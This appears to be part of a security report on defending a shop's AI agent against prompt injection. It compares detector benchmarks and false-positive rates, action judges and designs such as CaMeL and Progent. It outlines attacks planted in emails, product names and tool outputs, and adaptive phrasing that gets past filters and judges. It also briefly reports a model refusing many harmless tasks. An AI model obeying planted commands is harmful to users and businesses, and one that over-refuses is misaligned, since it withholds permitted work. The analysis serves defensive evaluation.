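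AgentDojo (2024) is a simulated environment for testing attacks on agents and defences against them. It has 97 user tasks in four settings: an office workspace with email and a calendar, a travel service, a bank, and the workplace chat service Slack. Each task comes with a correct sequence of tool calls. The simulated data also contains places where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the description of a calendar event. A researcher plants an attack there, lets an agent work on the task, and records whether it finished the user's job and whether it carried out the attacker's goal, which is always an action.

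τ-bench simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline, which makes it the closest of the three to the shop. Its authors built it to measure how well agents do their work, so it contains no attacks. BIPIA has no working agent at all. It consists of emails, tables and answers to programming questions, with attack text inserted at the start, middle or end.

Liu needed some tool outputs known to be harmless and others known to contain an attack. To collect the harmless ones, Liu's software executed each task's correct tool calls in a clean environment, without a language model, and saved the outputs, 339 from AgentDojo and 1,533 from τ-bench. Liu then planted attacks in the data, repeated the same calls, and counted an output as injected if it differed from the clean version. Searching for the attack text had failed because AgentDojo rewraps long lines when it formats its records.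 In τ-bench, Liu put the attacks in product names, which outside sellers write on a marketplace.

Liu mainly measured detection rates at a 1% false-positive rate, setting each detector's threshold so that it flagged one harmless output in a hundred and then counting the attacks it caught. At its default threshold, the detector PIGuard caught 73.1% of AgentDojo's injected outputs but also flagged 20% of the harmless ones in the same set. Raising the threshold to cut false positives to 1% reduced its detection rate to 2.1%.

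The table gives nine of the seventeen results. The first three columns show detection at a 1% false-positive rate. The last two show the share of harmless tasks that each filter would have stopped at its default threshold, assuming one flagged output is enough to stop a task.

| Filter | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught | Harmless AgentDojo tasks stopped | Harmless τ-bench tasks stopped |
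|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 17.5% | 67.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% | 28.9% | 6.7% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 59.8% | 20.9% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% | 69.1% | 80.3% |
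| Judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% | – | 9.0% |
| Judge (Llama-3.1-8B) | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% | – | 9.6% |

PIGuard ranked first of fifteen detectors on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. Across all fifteen, the rank correlation between those two benchmarks was 0.01, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Choosing a filter by its BIPIA rank would therefore have worked about as well on AgentDojo as choosing one at random. The correlation between the two agent benchmarks was also low, at 0.28.

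Some detectors also raise many false alarms. Four of the fifteen would have stopped more than half of AgentDojo's harmless tasks. In one of these tasks, the user wanted to change a password and pay a bill, and PIGuard gave the maximum score of 1.00 to the tool's short confirmation that the password had been updated. A detector that rarely flags ordinary prose can still flag many harmless tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of business emails and 0.5% of web pages, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench's. However, detectors' false-positive rates on the two agent benchmarks were correlated, with a rank correlation of 0.67, so a team can learn something useful about these rates by testing on similar data.

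### Why the scores do not carry over

Liu's explanation is that a detector works on inputs with the same form as its training data. PIGuard's published training data contains 1,116 complete BIPIA items. The attacks in Liu's test were not among them, but they came from the same generator and were embedded in the same kinds of emails and tables.

In a second comparison, training on an attack's wording did not help PIGuard detect that attack inside tool outputs. The attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench came from a collection of 62, and PIGuard's training data included 53 of them, but only as short prompts. Inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught those 53 attacks 52.1% of the time and the other nine 55.8% of the time.

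Horizon-Labs also fits this explanation. Its developers trained it on documents and tool responses with planted instructions, Liu found no overlap between its training data and any of the three benchmarks, and it led on both agent benchmarks. Other filters fit less well. Sheltron's developers also report training on agent-style inputs, yet it caught only a fifth of AgentDojo's attacks. Prompt Guard 2's developers report no such training, yet it caught more than two-thirds. Wolf Defender's developers keep its training data secret and evaluated it on a benchmark built from AgentDojo's attacks, which may inflate its AgentDojo score. Only the developers of PIGuard and Horizon-Labs publish enough for an audit, so a claim of training on agent inputs is a good reason to shortlist a filter, but only weak evidence that it can be trusted.

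An earlier test by Mozilla.ai may have overstated how well PIGuard detects indirect injection. PIGuard caught 96% of BIPIA's email attacks and 94% of its table attacks, and Mozilla.ai called it an effective detector. But the test's harmless examples were ordinary prompts from a different collection, so a detector could have scored well partly by telling emails and tables from prompts.

Small changes in how text is presented to a filter can also affect its false-positive rate. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's records, leaving only the values, PIGuard's false positives fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it caught about as many attacks as before. Sheltron accepts a label for the source of a text. Switching from the generic label to the one for tool results cut its false-positive rate on τ-bench from 85.6% to 4.4%. These changes take little effort, but they didn't make up for unsuitable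 training data. At a 1% false-positive rate, PIGuard and ProtectAI v2 still caught less than 15% of AgentDojo's attacks.

Detection also depends on the attacker's goal. Some BIPIA injections are instructions to do an unrelated, harmless task, and no filter except PIGuard caught more than 39% of these. Others change how the model answers the user's question. These are more serious for the shop, because a clerk who approves refunds relies on the agent's answer. Sheltron caught 87% of them and the Qwen judge 1%. Liu had prompted the judges to look only for actions the user had not requested, so a broader prompt might have caught more, but it is unknown how many false alarms it would have added.

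Several features of the study limit what the shop can conclude from it. Liu set each threshold on the same harmless outputs used for scoring, which favours the filters. The two judges are small models from 2024, and a current large model would probably do better. One of their results is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of 26.6% to 75.2% for the Llama judge on AgentDojo. Liu could not test closed commercial services, so the study has no figures for Prompt Shields or Model Armor.

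Meta reports that Prompt Guard 2 prevented 81.2% of attacks on AgentDojo when the filter was allowed to reduce the agent's usefulness by 3%. Liu's lower figure is the share of injected outputs flagged when 1% of harmless outputs are also flagged. Both figures can be right because they measure different things.

### Filters that judge actions

The fifteen detectors check the agent's inputs. Some developers use a content-safety filter they already have to check what the agent is about to do. One such filter, Meta's Llama Guard 3, classifies text as safe or unsafe by categories of harmful content. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, tested it on a hand-made set of 60 tool calls, some of which broke rules on matters such as privacy and payments. It caught 85% of the violations and wrongly blocked 9% of the permitted calls. On AgentDojo, it caught 54% of the attack goals and blocked 10% of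 the harmless items.

The second test was small, with 54% representing 19 of AgentDojo's 35 attack goals. The figure isn't comparable with Liu's because the test used instructions with no surrounding record. Still, a drop of that size makes sense, because a filter that has learned to recognise violence and hate has few cues for detecting harm in an ordinary bank transfer.

The text of an action often doesn't show whether it is legitimate, because the same payment is fine if the user asked for it and theft if the instruction came from an email. Ray tested whether judges can tell the difference, using 123 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair had the same tool call and the same instruction, and only the stated source of the instruction changed, from the user to a tool output, so a judge that saw only the call would score 50%. When shown the source, a model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable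 numbers inside it) scored 56.1%, and one with 7 billion scored 96.7%. Judges can therefore be quite good at telling these cases apart, provided that the shop's software tracks where each text came from and passes that on to them.

A good score on fixed examples doesn't guarantee a good result in a running agent. Ray placed judges in front of a small agent's tools and ran 949 AgentDojo episodes with each setup. Without a judge, attacks succeeded in 4.7% of episodes. The 3-billion-parameter judge cut this to 0.4%, but by blocking 78% of all tool calls, and the agent's success at its tasks fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. The 7-billion-parameter judge, with a stricter standard for blocking, blocked only 12% of calls. Attacks succeeded in 3.2% of its episodes, and the drop from 4.7% could be due to chance.

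Blocking also changes what the agent does next. In a repeat with 389 matched pairs of episodes, Ray found five pairs in which the attack succeeded only with the stricter gate, because the agent tried something else after a refusal. The gate prevented 34 attacks in the same run, so it was worth having on that measure. Nobody could have predicted those five cases from the judge's scores on separate examples.

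Such judges find accidents even harder to detect. A filter that could recognise a mistaken refund would help the shop with its runaway-behaviour entries. Mozilla.ai tested two customisable judges, FlowJudge and GLIDER, on a similar task, using 13,054 tool calls. Some were correct, and others were faulty because they lacked details or were unrelated to the request. FlowJudge found 4% of the cases it was meant to pick out and GLIDER found 32%, and more than half of each judge's selections were mistaken. With three worked examples in its prompt, FlowJudge found 52%.

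FlowJudge was also inconsistent across repeated runs on the same data. Its agreement with itself was about 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One correct call, a lookup of a traffic violation, got full marks in one run and a lower score in two others. In one of those two, the written explanation described the call as having every detail it needed, then gave a missing detail as the reason for the lower score. Mozilla.ai stresses that these judges were not built for tool calls. The results are from November 2025 and concern small models, so they show that an off-the-shelf judge can fail badly at this job, not that every judge will.

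### What the rates mean at 10,000 outputs a day

Suppose ten of the shop's 10,000 daily tool outputs contain an injection. The shop buys a filter that catches 70% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, roughly matching the larger Prompt Guard 2 model's results on AgentDojo. On an average day the filter catches seven injections and misses three. It also flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless outputs, so only about one in fifteen of its 107 alarms is real.

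This is the base-rate effect, in which even a low false-positive rate produces more false alarms than true ones when attacks are rare. A clerk who spent two minutes checking each alarm would spend more than three and a half hours a day on them and find nothing wrong in fourteen cases out of fifteen.

If the filter stops tasks by itself, its false alarms delay customers. A harmless task with ten outputs gets through only if the filter passes all ten. If the errors are independent, the chance of that is 0.99^10, or 90.4%, so the filter stops about 9.6% of harmless tasks. At the shop, that means roughly 95 customers a day have a refund or reply stalled unnecessarily.

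The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because a filter that wrongly flags one order record because of its format will probably flag the next one too. In Liu's data, PIGuard wrongly flagged 29.5% of the clean outputs in AgentDojo, which has about three and a half outputs per task. If its errors were independent and every task had the average number of outputs, PIGuard would have stopped about 71% of tasks, but it stopped 59.8%. The shop's real figure would probably be somewhat below 9.6% too, but of the same order of magnitude.

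A better filter raises fewer false alarms, though it is hard to know how many fewer. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of AgentDojo's 339 harmless outputs, but that is still statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.9%, or 90 a day at the shop. It flagged none of τ-bench's 1,533 either, which lowers the bound to about 0.2%, or 20 a day, if the shop's outputs resemble τ-bench's. The simplest way to find the shop's actual rate is to run the filter on its own outputs without blocking anything. Model Armor has an "inspect only" mode for this. Microsoft lets customers flag without blocking for models, but not yet for agents.

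If ten injections arrive each day and the agent obeys one in fifty, the rate the shop assumed when it ranked its threats, catching seven of the ten would cut harmful actions from about 73 a year to about 22. This assumes that the injections the filter misses are no more persuasive than the ones it catches.

### When the attacker knows the filter

A detection rate of 70% is an average over many different wordings, not the chance of stopping any given attack. A classifier gives the same text the same score every time, so once a thief finds a wording that passes, the filter will pass nearly every copy. It would therefore hardly reduce the €40,000 that the shop could lose to repeated emails in one morning.

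Liu took all the attacks from public benchmarks and therefore calls the detection rates upper bounds. Attackers who adapt to a defence do much better. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that attacks tuned to each defence got past 12 recent ones, with success rates above 90% for most, although the majority of those defences were originally published with attack success rates near zero. Meta also lists attacks designed to get past Prompt Guard 2 among the model's limitations.

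Even an attacker who makes no such effort can get more attacks past a judge. In July 2026, Ray added one fixed, reassuring phrase to each of AgentDojo's 35 attack goals and showed them to 11 judges. Eight of the judges then missed clearly more attacks, with miss rates rising by 20 to 60 percentage points. Two Claude models from 2025 missed fewer, but with only 35 items, that difference could be chance.

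## When is a list of detections a product argument and not a threat model?

Suppose a supplier sold the shop a filter that caught every attack in every category on its detection list and never raised a false alarm. The shop would still not know how safe its agent was. The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A detection list starts from what the control can see.
2. A threat model starts from what could be harmed.
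3. A threat that the control cannot see therefore never gets onto the detection list.
4. So full marks on the list say nothing about the threats left out.

A detection list is a good way to show what a product finds, but it becomes a product argument when someone presents it as an account of what could go wrong.

### Testing the argument

Most detection lists start from the control, though some suppliers go part of the way towards a threat model. For each type of attack that Prompt Shields covers, Microsoft names an attacker, an entry point and an objective. Its setup guide for the Foundry platform starts from the customer's agent, with questions about whether it calls external tools and whether it can take consequential actions, such as sending emails or modifying records. The shop would answer yes to both, and Microsoft would recommend scanning tool outputs and checking planned actions.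 But the shop's answers would not mention the clerk or the €200 limit, and they would lead only to controls that Microsoft supplies.

The second premise matches the Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating security products, which defines a threat as "an adverse action performed by a threat agent on an asset". Starting from assets doesn't make a threat model complete. For example, the shop's register omitted log tampering until the shop compared it with OpenAI's table. But readers of the register can pick an asset and ask what else might happen to it, a starting point that a detection list doesn't give them.

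The third premise is true of a list on any given day, but lists grow as suppliers add features. Some threats will probably never be listed, because they exist only in one customer's system. Vissers, in *Why AI security must move beyond guardrails*, describes an email assistant that sorted messages by its user's rules. An attacker added a comment that gave the email its own sorting labels, and the assistant obeyed them. The comment looked like an ordinary remark to a text filter. As a remedy, Vissers recommends software that learns an agent's normal behaviour and reports departures from it. Vissers's company, Blue41, sells such software. It has a gap too, because an agent that has granted over-generous refunds from its first day would look normal.

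The conclusion is a little too strong, because some unlisted harms can happen only after a listed attack has succeeded, and a filter that stops the attack also prevents those harms. If a planted command makes the agent write a false summary for the clerk, catching the command protects the clerk, even if the supplier never considered that harm. But a perfect score on the listed attacks doesn't show whether the filter prevents harms with other causes, such as a false summary that the agent writes by mistake.

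### A filter's categories beside the register

Google Cloud's Model Armor has a typical set of categories: prompt injection and jailbreaks, sensitive data, malicious web addresses, and five kinds of abusive or dangerous content. Suppose the shop runs a filter with these categories on every tool output and everything the agent sends. In the table, a threat is "addressed" if the filter has a category for it and checks the place where it would appear, even if the filter doesn't always work.

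| Threat | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| I1: planted command, then a refund | Addressed | The filter scans the email for commands |
| I2: planted text in the agent's notes | Partly | It scans the web page, but a false rule stated as a fact may contain no command |
| I3: complaint worded to sway the agent | Untouched | The email contains no instruction and nothing abusive |
| D1: planted command, then an email with customer records | Addressed | It can catch the command on the way in and some kinds of data on the way out |
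| D2: planted command, then a web address with data in it | Addressed | It can catch the command, though not data that the agent has encoded |
| D3: wrong record or wrong recipient | Partly | It can stop a reply that contains a card number, but cannot tell whose address belongs there |
| H1: false summary for the clerk | Partly | It can catch a command to falsify the summary, but not the agent's own error |
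| H2: false email to a customer | Partly | It can catch a planted command or a malicious link, but not an untrue sentence |
| H3: too many approval requests | Untouched | Each request is harmless by itself |
| R1: repeated emails or payments | Untouched | Each call looks normal, and the filter keeps no history |
| R2: false entry in an order record | Untouched | "Returned" is an ordinary value for that field |
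| R3: one large refund split into three | Untouched | Each refund is within the limit |

The filter addresses three threats, partly addresses four and leaves five untouched. One of those five, H3, is the only threat the shop rated high for both likelihood and damage. The filter could make H3 worse, because a clerk who has to check the filter's alarms has less time for refund requests.

Whether Model Armor flags personal data also depends on its settings. The basic configuration checks for card and financial account numbers, two kinds of US identity number, and Google Cloud credentials and keys. It does not check for customers' addresses or order histories, which the shop most wants to protect. An advanced configuration lets the shop add other types of data, but a rule that blocked addresses would also block the shop's many legitimate replies that contain one.

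A different filter would get different verdicts. If Microsoft's task adherence check on planned actions worked as intended, it could partly address I3 and all three R threats, leaving only H3 untouched. The existing judges Mozilla.ai tested were poor at spotting faulty tool calls, so the shop would want to see results before changing the table. It could test the check on the over-generous refund and the false "returned" mark that the register already describes.

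The comparison can also reveal threats missing from the register. Model Armor's five categories of abusive or dangerous content match none of the twelve threats, but an abusive email from the shop's address would damage its reputation, and the register omits that threat. The shop can add it or decide that it is too unlikely to matter.

### Signs of a product argument

A buyer can often recognise a product argument without building such a table. These are the usual signs:

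- The supplier names attack techniques but no assets, so the buyer can't tell what would be lost if one succeeded.
- Nobody has described the attacker. A bored customer, a thief who can send a thousand emails and a thief who owns a copy of the filter are very different opponents.
- There are no exclusions.
- The product solves every problem on the list. A threat model nearly always ends with some residual risk, and a list without any was probably drawn up from the product's features.
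- The supplier gives a percentage without the test set or the false-positive rate.

No single sign settles whether a list of detections is a product argument. Google Cloud, for example, gives no detection rate for Model Armor but is frank about the product's limits. Broad claims of coverage deserve more suspicion. In *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026), AWS promises defences against "the top security and safety risks with AI agent workloads", and gives prompt injection and the exposure of sensitive data as examples. Both are serious risks that text filters look for. A buyer should ask who ranked the risks and whether they considered others, such as a repeated payment.

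### What tool makers claimed, and how they took to testing

Palit and Woods (2025), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions*, compared suppliers' claims with results. In the summer of 2024 they found 13 products that filter a language model's inputs and outputs, nine of them closed-source. They compiled each product's claimed features from websites, documentation and marketing brochures, and relied on press releases for some closed products that lacked technical documentation. The makers of all 13 claimed their products defended against prompt injection, and most also claimed to cover jailbreaks and leaks of personal data. Far fewer claimed any protection against attacks that overload a system or make it unavailable.

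Palit and Woods could test only seven of the products because most closed-source suppliers did not take part. Four of the nine offered a free trial. Lakera gave the researchers free access to its product, and they took this as a sign of openness to outside scrutiny.

The researchers wrote or generated 500 prompts for four imaginary applications, including a banking assistant and a translator, and ran them with and without each application's standing instructions placed before them. They also used 662 prompts from a public collection by the company Deepset. The table gives results for four of the products and, as a baseline, for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a general-purpose model that the researchers asked to classify prompts. Each cell shows the share of attacks caught, then the share of harmless prompts flagged.

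| Filter | 500 prompts alone | With standing instructions | Deepset prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 50.1% / 5.7% | 70.9% / 14.0% | 70.7% / 0.7% |
| LLM Guard | 60.4% / 12.3% | 56.2% / 36.3% | 41.4% / 1.0% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 36.4% / 6.6% | 48.0% / 7.4% | 38.9% / 0.0% |
| Calypso AI Moderator | 30.0% / 8.2% | 31.9% / 9.9% | 44.4% / 7.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 93.9% / 43.8% | 98.9% / 85.9% | 95.0% / 43.1% |

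The last row shows why a detection rate needs to be reported with its false-positive rate. A supplier could have advertised that GPT-3.5 Turbo catches 98.9% of attacks without mentioning that it also flagged about 104 of the 121 harmless prompts. The 98.9% conflicts with the researchers' breakdown by type of attack, which has the same model missing every hand-written attack, but the false alarms alone would make it useless as a filter. An accuracy figure can mislead just as badly. Attacks made up 75.8% of the 500 prompts, so a program that flagged everything would have been 75.8% accurate, close to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 78.4%.

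These products are more than two years old, and the prompts resemble a hostile user's messages to a chatbot more than a stranger's email read by an agent, so the scores are a poor guide to what the shop could buy today. They are more useful for checking the products' claims. All 13 products had "prompt injection" on their feature lists, but the four in the table caught between 30% and 60% of the same set of attacks.

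### Why 95% can be a failing grade

Willison is "deeply suspicious" of guardrail products that claim to capture 95% of attacks, because in the security of web applications "95% is very much a failing grade". The remark makes sense for anything an attacker can try repeatedly at little cost. If a filter misses 5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets past it is

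1 − 0.95^*n*

A thief's chance of at least one success is 5% with one email, 48.7% with 13, 51.2% with 14 and 90% with 45.

Even if a thief's email gets past the filter, the agent must still obey the command planted in it, and the shop assumed earlier that it obeys one in fifty. Without a filter, the thief would need 35 emails for an even chance of a refund. With the filter, each email has a 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1% chance of working, so the thief would need 693. The filter would also flag about 658 of those, so anyone who checked its log would see the attack. If nobody checks, the thief can send all 693 for almost nothing.

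The calculation assumes independent attempts, but real attempts can affect each other in ways that make success more or less likely. An attacker who learns from each failure will succeed sooner than the formula predicts. The shop's thief knows whether each attempt worked, because the money either arrives or doesn't, and can then reuse whatever wording worked.

Repetition can also help the shop, which can block the sender after the first alarm. If the filter always scores the same email the same way, a thief who sends it 14 times still has only a 5% chance of getting past.

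Misses also tend to cluster by type of attack. Palit and Woods generated some of their attacks with two testing programs, Garak and PromptMap. With the standing instructions included, Lakera Guard missed none of Garak's attacks and 83% of PromptMap's. The groups were small, and Palit and Woods warn that these results have low statistical power. If a filter did behave this way, an attacker using Garak's style could fail repeatedly while one using PromptMap's would probably succeed on the first attempt, and the average miss rate would not describe either attacker's chances.

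### A precedent: the Windows 2000 certificate

Buyers of ordinary software have faced a similar problem. Under the Common Criteria, a laboratory evaluates a product against a written security target, which can follow a standard set of requirements called a protection profile. The result includes an Evaluation Assurance Level from 1 to 7, which indicates how thorough the evaluation was. Microsoft (2002) announced that Windows 2000 had reached level 4 for "the broadest set of real-world scenarios yet achieved by any operating system". The announcement did not mention the protection profile.

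That profile was the NSA's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999). The NSA wrote it for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needs protection against "inadvertent or casual attempts" to breach security, and excluded determined attacks by hostile, well-funded opponents. The NSA also assumed that every other system on the network was under the same management. The profile lists no threats, because the NSA derived its requirements from security policies.

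Jonathan Shapiro, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, attacked the certificate in *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*. He wrote that a rating without its requirements "tells you absolutely nothing useful". If a customer needs software that paints the screen black, a certificate for software that very reliably paints it red is no help. Shapiro said that, in plain English, the profile meant users should keep Windows 2000 off the internet and not run email on it.

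Some of the criticism went too far. Shapiro complained that a level 4 evaluation need not examine the software at all. But the *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002), from NIAP, the US body that oversaw the evaluation, describes how evaluators ran the full automated test suite on five configurations and added their own tests. NIAP also expected that ordinary users might try to get round the controls, so the assumed environment was not entirely friendly. Microsoft was not unusual, either. The Register's *How to get certified security for Win2k, by Microsoft* (2002) mocked the assumptions but added that other makers' certificates were much the same, and Shapiro conceded that no more complete profile for operating systems existed. In *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (2004), Jarvis blamed people who misunderstand and overstate what such a level means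 for a product's security.

They could all argue about the certificate because its assumptions were public. A company could read the profile, see that its own network was connected to strangers' machines, and discount the rating. Microsoft encouraged this. *The New Common Criteria Security Evaluation Scheme and the Windows 2000 Evaluation*, its page for technical staff, says customers can use the scheme to compare their own requirements with the standard. It also warns that the recommended settings were "specifically targeted at achieving Common Criteria certification". A company that buys a guardrail filter because of its detection list usually has no comparable document stating the filter's assumptions.

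### What detection lists are good for

A detection list can serve as a filter's data sheet, which describes the product and isn't expected to cover the rest of the system. The list helps a buyer rule out filters that don't scan tool outputs, for example, or that look only for American identity numbers.

Filters also stop attacks that happen in practice. Palit and Woods cite earlier research finding that the vast majority of attacks on machine-learning systems use primitive techniques rather than the elaborate ones researchers study. A company that gets fifty copied-and-pasted injections for every carefully designed one has good reason to block the fifty automatically.

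Filters are also easy to add. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* describes three checkpoints that a developer can put around an agent's tools without changing the tools or the agent's logic. Removing the web tool or redesigning the approval process would protect the shop more thoroughly against some threats, but either could take weeks, and the shop could run a filter in the meantime.

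The filter's logs may be as useful as its blocking. The shop rated the likelihood of I1 as medium without any data. If it logged alarms for a month and a clerk checked a sample for false ones, the shop would have a first count of how many planted commands arrive. The count would be too low, because it would omit whatever the filter missed, but it would be better than a guess.

Many suppliers describe their filters this modestly. Microsoft (2025) presents Prompt Shields as one layer, alongside techniques that make the model less likely to obey injected instructions and measures that limit the damage when it does. In *Deliverance AI’s CEO says no agent platform can stop every hijacking*, an interview by Constantin (2026), Mick McNeil says, "No vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection." His company, Deliverance AI, sells controls for banks' agents and screens what those agents read,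 but he regards the limits on their tools and data as the real protection.

### What a supplier would have to add

The Common Criteria offer a way to turn a detection list into something a threat model can use. They require each threat to be traced to at least one security objective, and each objective to at least one threat, policy or assumption. They also count accidents as possible threat agents, so threats like R1 can be included. The latest edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), keeps the sections on threats, assumptions and tracing.

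A supplier doesn't know the shop's assets, so it can't write the shop's threat model. But it could supply the following for each category on its list:

- the harm that the category is meant to prevent, and the kinds of asset involved;
- the text or action that the filter inspects, and the settings the customer must switch on first;
- the attacker in the supplier's tests, including whether that attacker knew about the filter and could keep trying;
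- the detection rate and false-positive rate at the same threshold, with the test set, its size, the date and the version of the filter;
- what happens when the filter is unavailable (Deliverance blocks the request by default);
- related harms that the filter does not cover and the customer must handle in some other way.

In a Common Criteria evaluation, the evaluators accept assumptions about a product's surroundings as true without testing them, but the supplier may not make assumptions about the product itself. A filter's supplier could therefore assume that the customer scans all tool outputs, which the customer can check, but not that the filter recognises reworded attacks, which the evaluation is meant to test.

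In its entry for I1, the supplier might state that the filter scans incoming emails once the customer enables scanning of tool outputs, and that it caught 70% of 500 planted commands while flagging 1% of 5,000 harmless emails. The supplier might also state that nobody in the test adapted the attacks and that the filter doesn't limit refunds. The shop could copy the detection rate into its register next to I1. It would put the last two statements under residual risk, along with the number of €200 refunds a thief could collect before somebody noticed.

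## What keeps injected instructions from becoming actions?

A filter is only one place where the shop can stop a planted command. In threat I1, a stranger's email makes the agent pay a refund the shop does not owe. The command passes eight points between the email and the payment, and the shop could stop it at any of them.

| Point | What happens | What could stop I1 there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The email reaches the shop's mail server | The server rejects forged or blocked senders |
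| 2 | The inbox tool returns the email | A guardrail filter flags the command |
| 3 | The email joins the clerk's task in the model's input | The shop keeps the email away from the model that chooses actions |
| 4 | The model reads the command | Training has taught the model to ignore it |
| 5 | The model proposes a refund | The shop's code compares the tool call with fixed rules |
| 6 | A refund above €200 goes to a clerk | The clerk refuses |
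| 7 | The shop's code passes the refund to the payment system | A daily cap or a check for duplicates holds it back |
| 8 | The money leaves | The log reveals the payment, and the shop tries to recover it |

Clever wording can defeat the filter and the training but not the daily cap, because the code that enforces the cap never reads the email.

The risk also depends on how much the clerk's request leaves open. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, sorted the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark by how much the user had left open. Against an undefended agent running on GPT-4o-mini, 43.3% of attacks succeeded when the request fixed both the action and its details, 63.9% when the agent had to read a detail such as the amount from outside text, and 87.5% when it had to find out from the text what to do. The last group had only 24 cases, but the order was the same on AgentDyn, a benchmark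 of more open-ended tasks. "Answer the next message in the inbox" leaves the action entirely open, so the shop could lower its risk by giving the agent narrower tasks.

### Training the model to ignore instructions in data

Model makers can train a model on examples in which a tool output contains a command and the right response is to carry on with the user's task. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, this way cut successful attacks from 4.24% to 0.91% on AgentDojo's easiest tasks. A second stage, which trained the model on preferred and rejected answers, cut them to zero. The model also completed slightly more of its users' tasks than before, but still only 28%. A model that weak may fail at the attacker's task for the same reasons it fails at the user's.

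Recent large models resist the standard attacks well. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran 949 attacks against each of five undefended models, using a version of AgentDojo they had adapted for teams of agents. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the zero doesn't mean GPT-5.5 is immune, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed and adaptive attackers have beaten every frontier model in a large test. In Ma and colleagues' test, adapting the attacks raised their success rate against Claude Haiku 4.5 from 0.3% to 1.8%, close to the one in fifty the shop assumed.

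Training requires almost no work from the shop, which only has to choose a well-trained model. But the shop can't inspect this protection, and it may change with every new version. A model can also be too cautious. Fable 5 refused many harmless tasks in the same benchmark, although Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that it associated the test environment with attacks and would refuse less in ordinary use.

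### Separating the plan from the data

Another approach is to assume that some model will be fooled and to give that model no power to act. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes the dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model reads the user's request and chooses the tool calls, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads that text and stores its answers under labels. The privileged model can refer to a label without seeing the answer stored under it.

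CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, turns this pattern into a working system. The privileged model writes its whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter then runs it. Suppose the clerk asks the agent to look at the newest email and pay any refund that the policy allows. Before anything opens the email, the privileged model could write:

```
email = read_newest_email()
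kind  = quarantined_model("Refund request, delivery question or other?", email)
order = quarantined_model("Which order number does it give?", email)
if kind == "refund request" and policy_allows(order):
    issue_refund(order)
```

Here `policy_allows` is ordinary code that checks the order's age and price. Suppose the email contains a command to pay €200 into a stranger's account and send out the customer list. Only the quarantined model reads the command, and it can only give a false answer to one of its two questions. The program has no line that sends an email, so the customer list isn't sent. `issue_refund` takes only an order number, so if the shop has built it to repay the card used for that order, no money goes to the stranger's account.

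The attacker can still supply somebody else's order number. Willison's original pattern did not handle false values like this, so CaMeL adds capabilities. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper on a successor system, explains that these are tags recording where a value came from and who may read it. Because `order` came from the email, it inherits the email's tag. Just before a tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the tags. The shop's policy could accept an order number from an email only if the sender is the customer on that order, and otherwise ask a clerk.

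Without these policies, the separation protects much less. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports new runs of CaMeL in which 138 of 141 injections in one category succeeded with the policy checks off. With the checks on, every attack failed, but the agent's usefulness collapsed.

### Rules on tool names and arguments

The shop can also leave the agent unchanged and check each tool call it proposes. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks calls against a list of rules that name a tool and set conditions on its arguments, such as "send messages only to Alice". Ordinary code blocks any call that no rule allows.

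A language model drafts the rules from the user's request and proposes changes after each tool output, because a fixed list of rules would be too loose for some tasks and too tight for others. A solver, a program that can prove whether one set of conditions contains another, compares the new rules with the old ones. Changes that only remove permissions take effect at once. Any change that adds permissions needs approval, so a model misled by injected instructions can't expand the agent's permissions on its own.

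This approach has a drawback for the shop. When a clerk asks the agent to answer the next message, the first rules might allow it only to read the inbox. An honest email about a cracked kettle would then prompt the drafting model to ask for permission to issue a refund, but a planted command could prompt the same request, so someone has to tell the two apart. On AgentDojo, 6% of rule changes needed approval. At the same rate, the shop's 10,000 daily tool outputs would produce 600 approval requests, or one every 48 seconds of an eight-hour day.

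Shi and colleagues also tested the system with the software automatically approving every addition to the rules. With GPT-4o, the attack success rate on AgentDojo still fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. The solver no longer blocks anything in this mode, so protection depends on the drafting model not being misled by the injected command. When a person reviewed the first rules and every addition, no attack succeeded.

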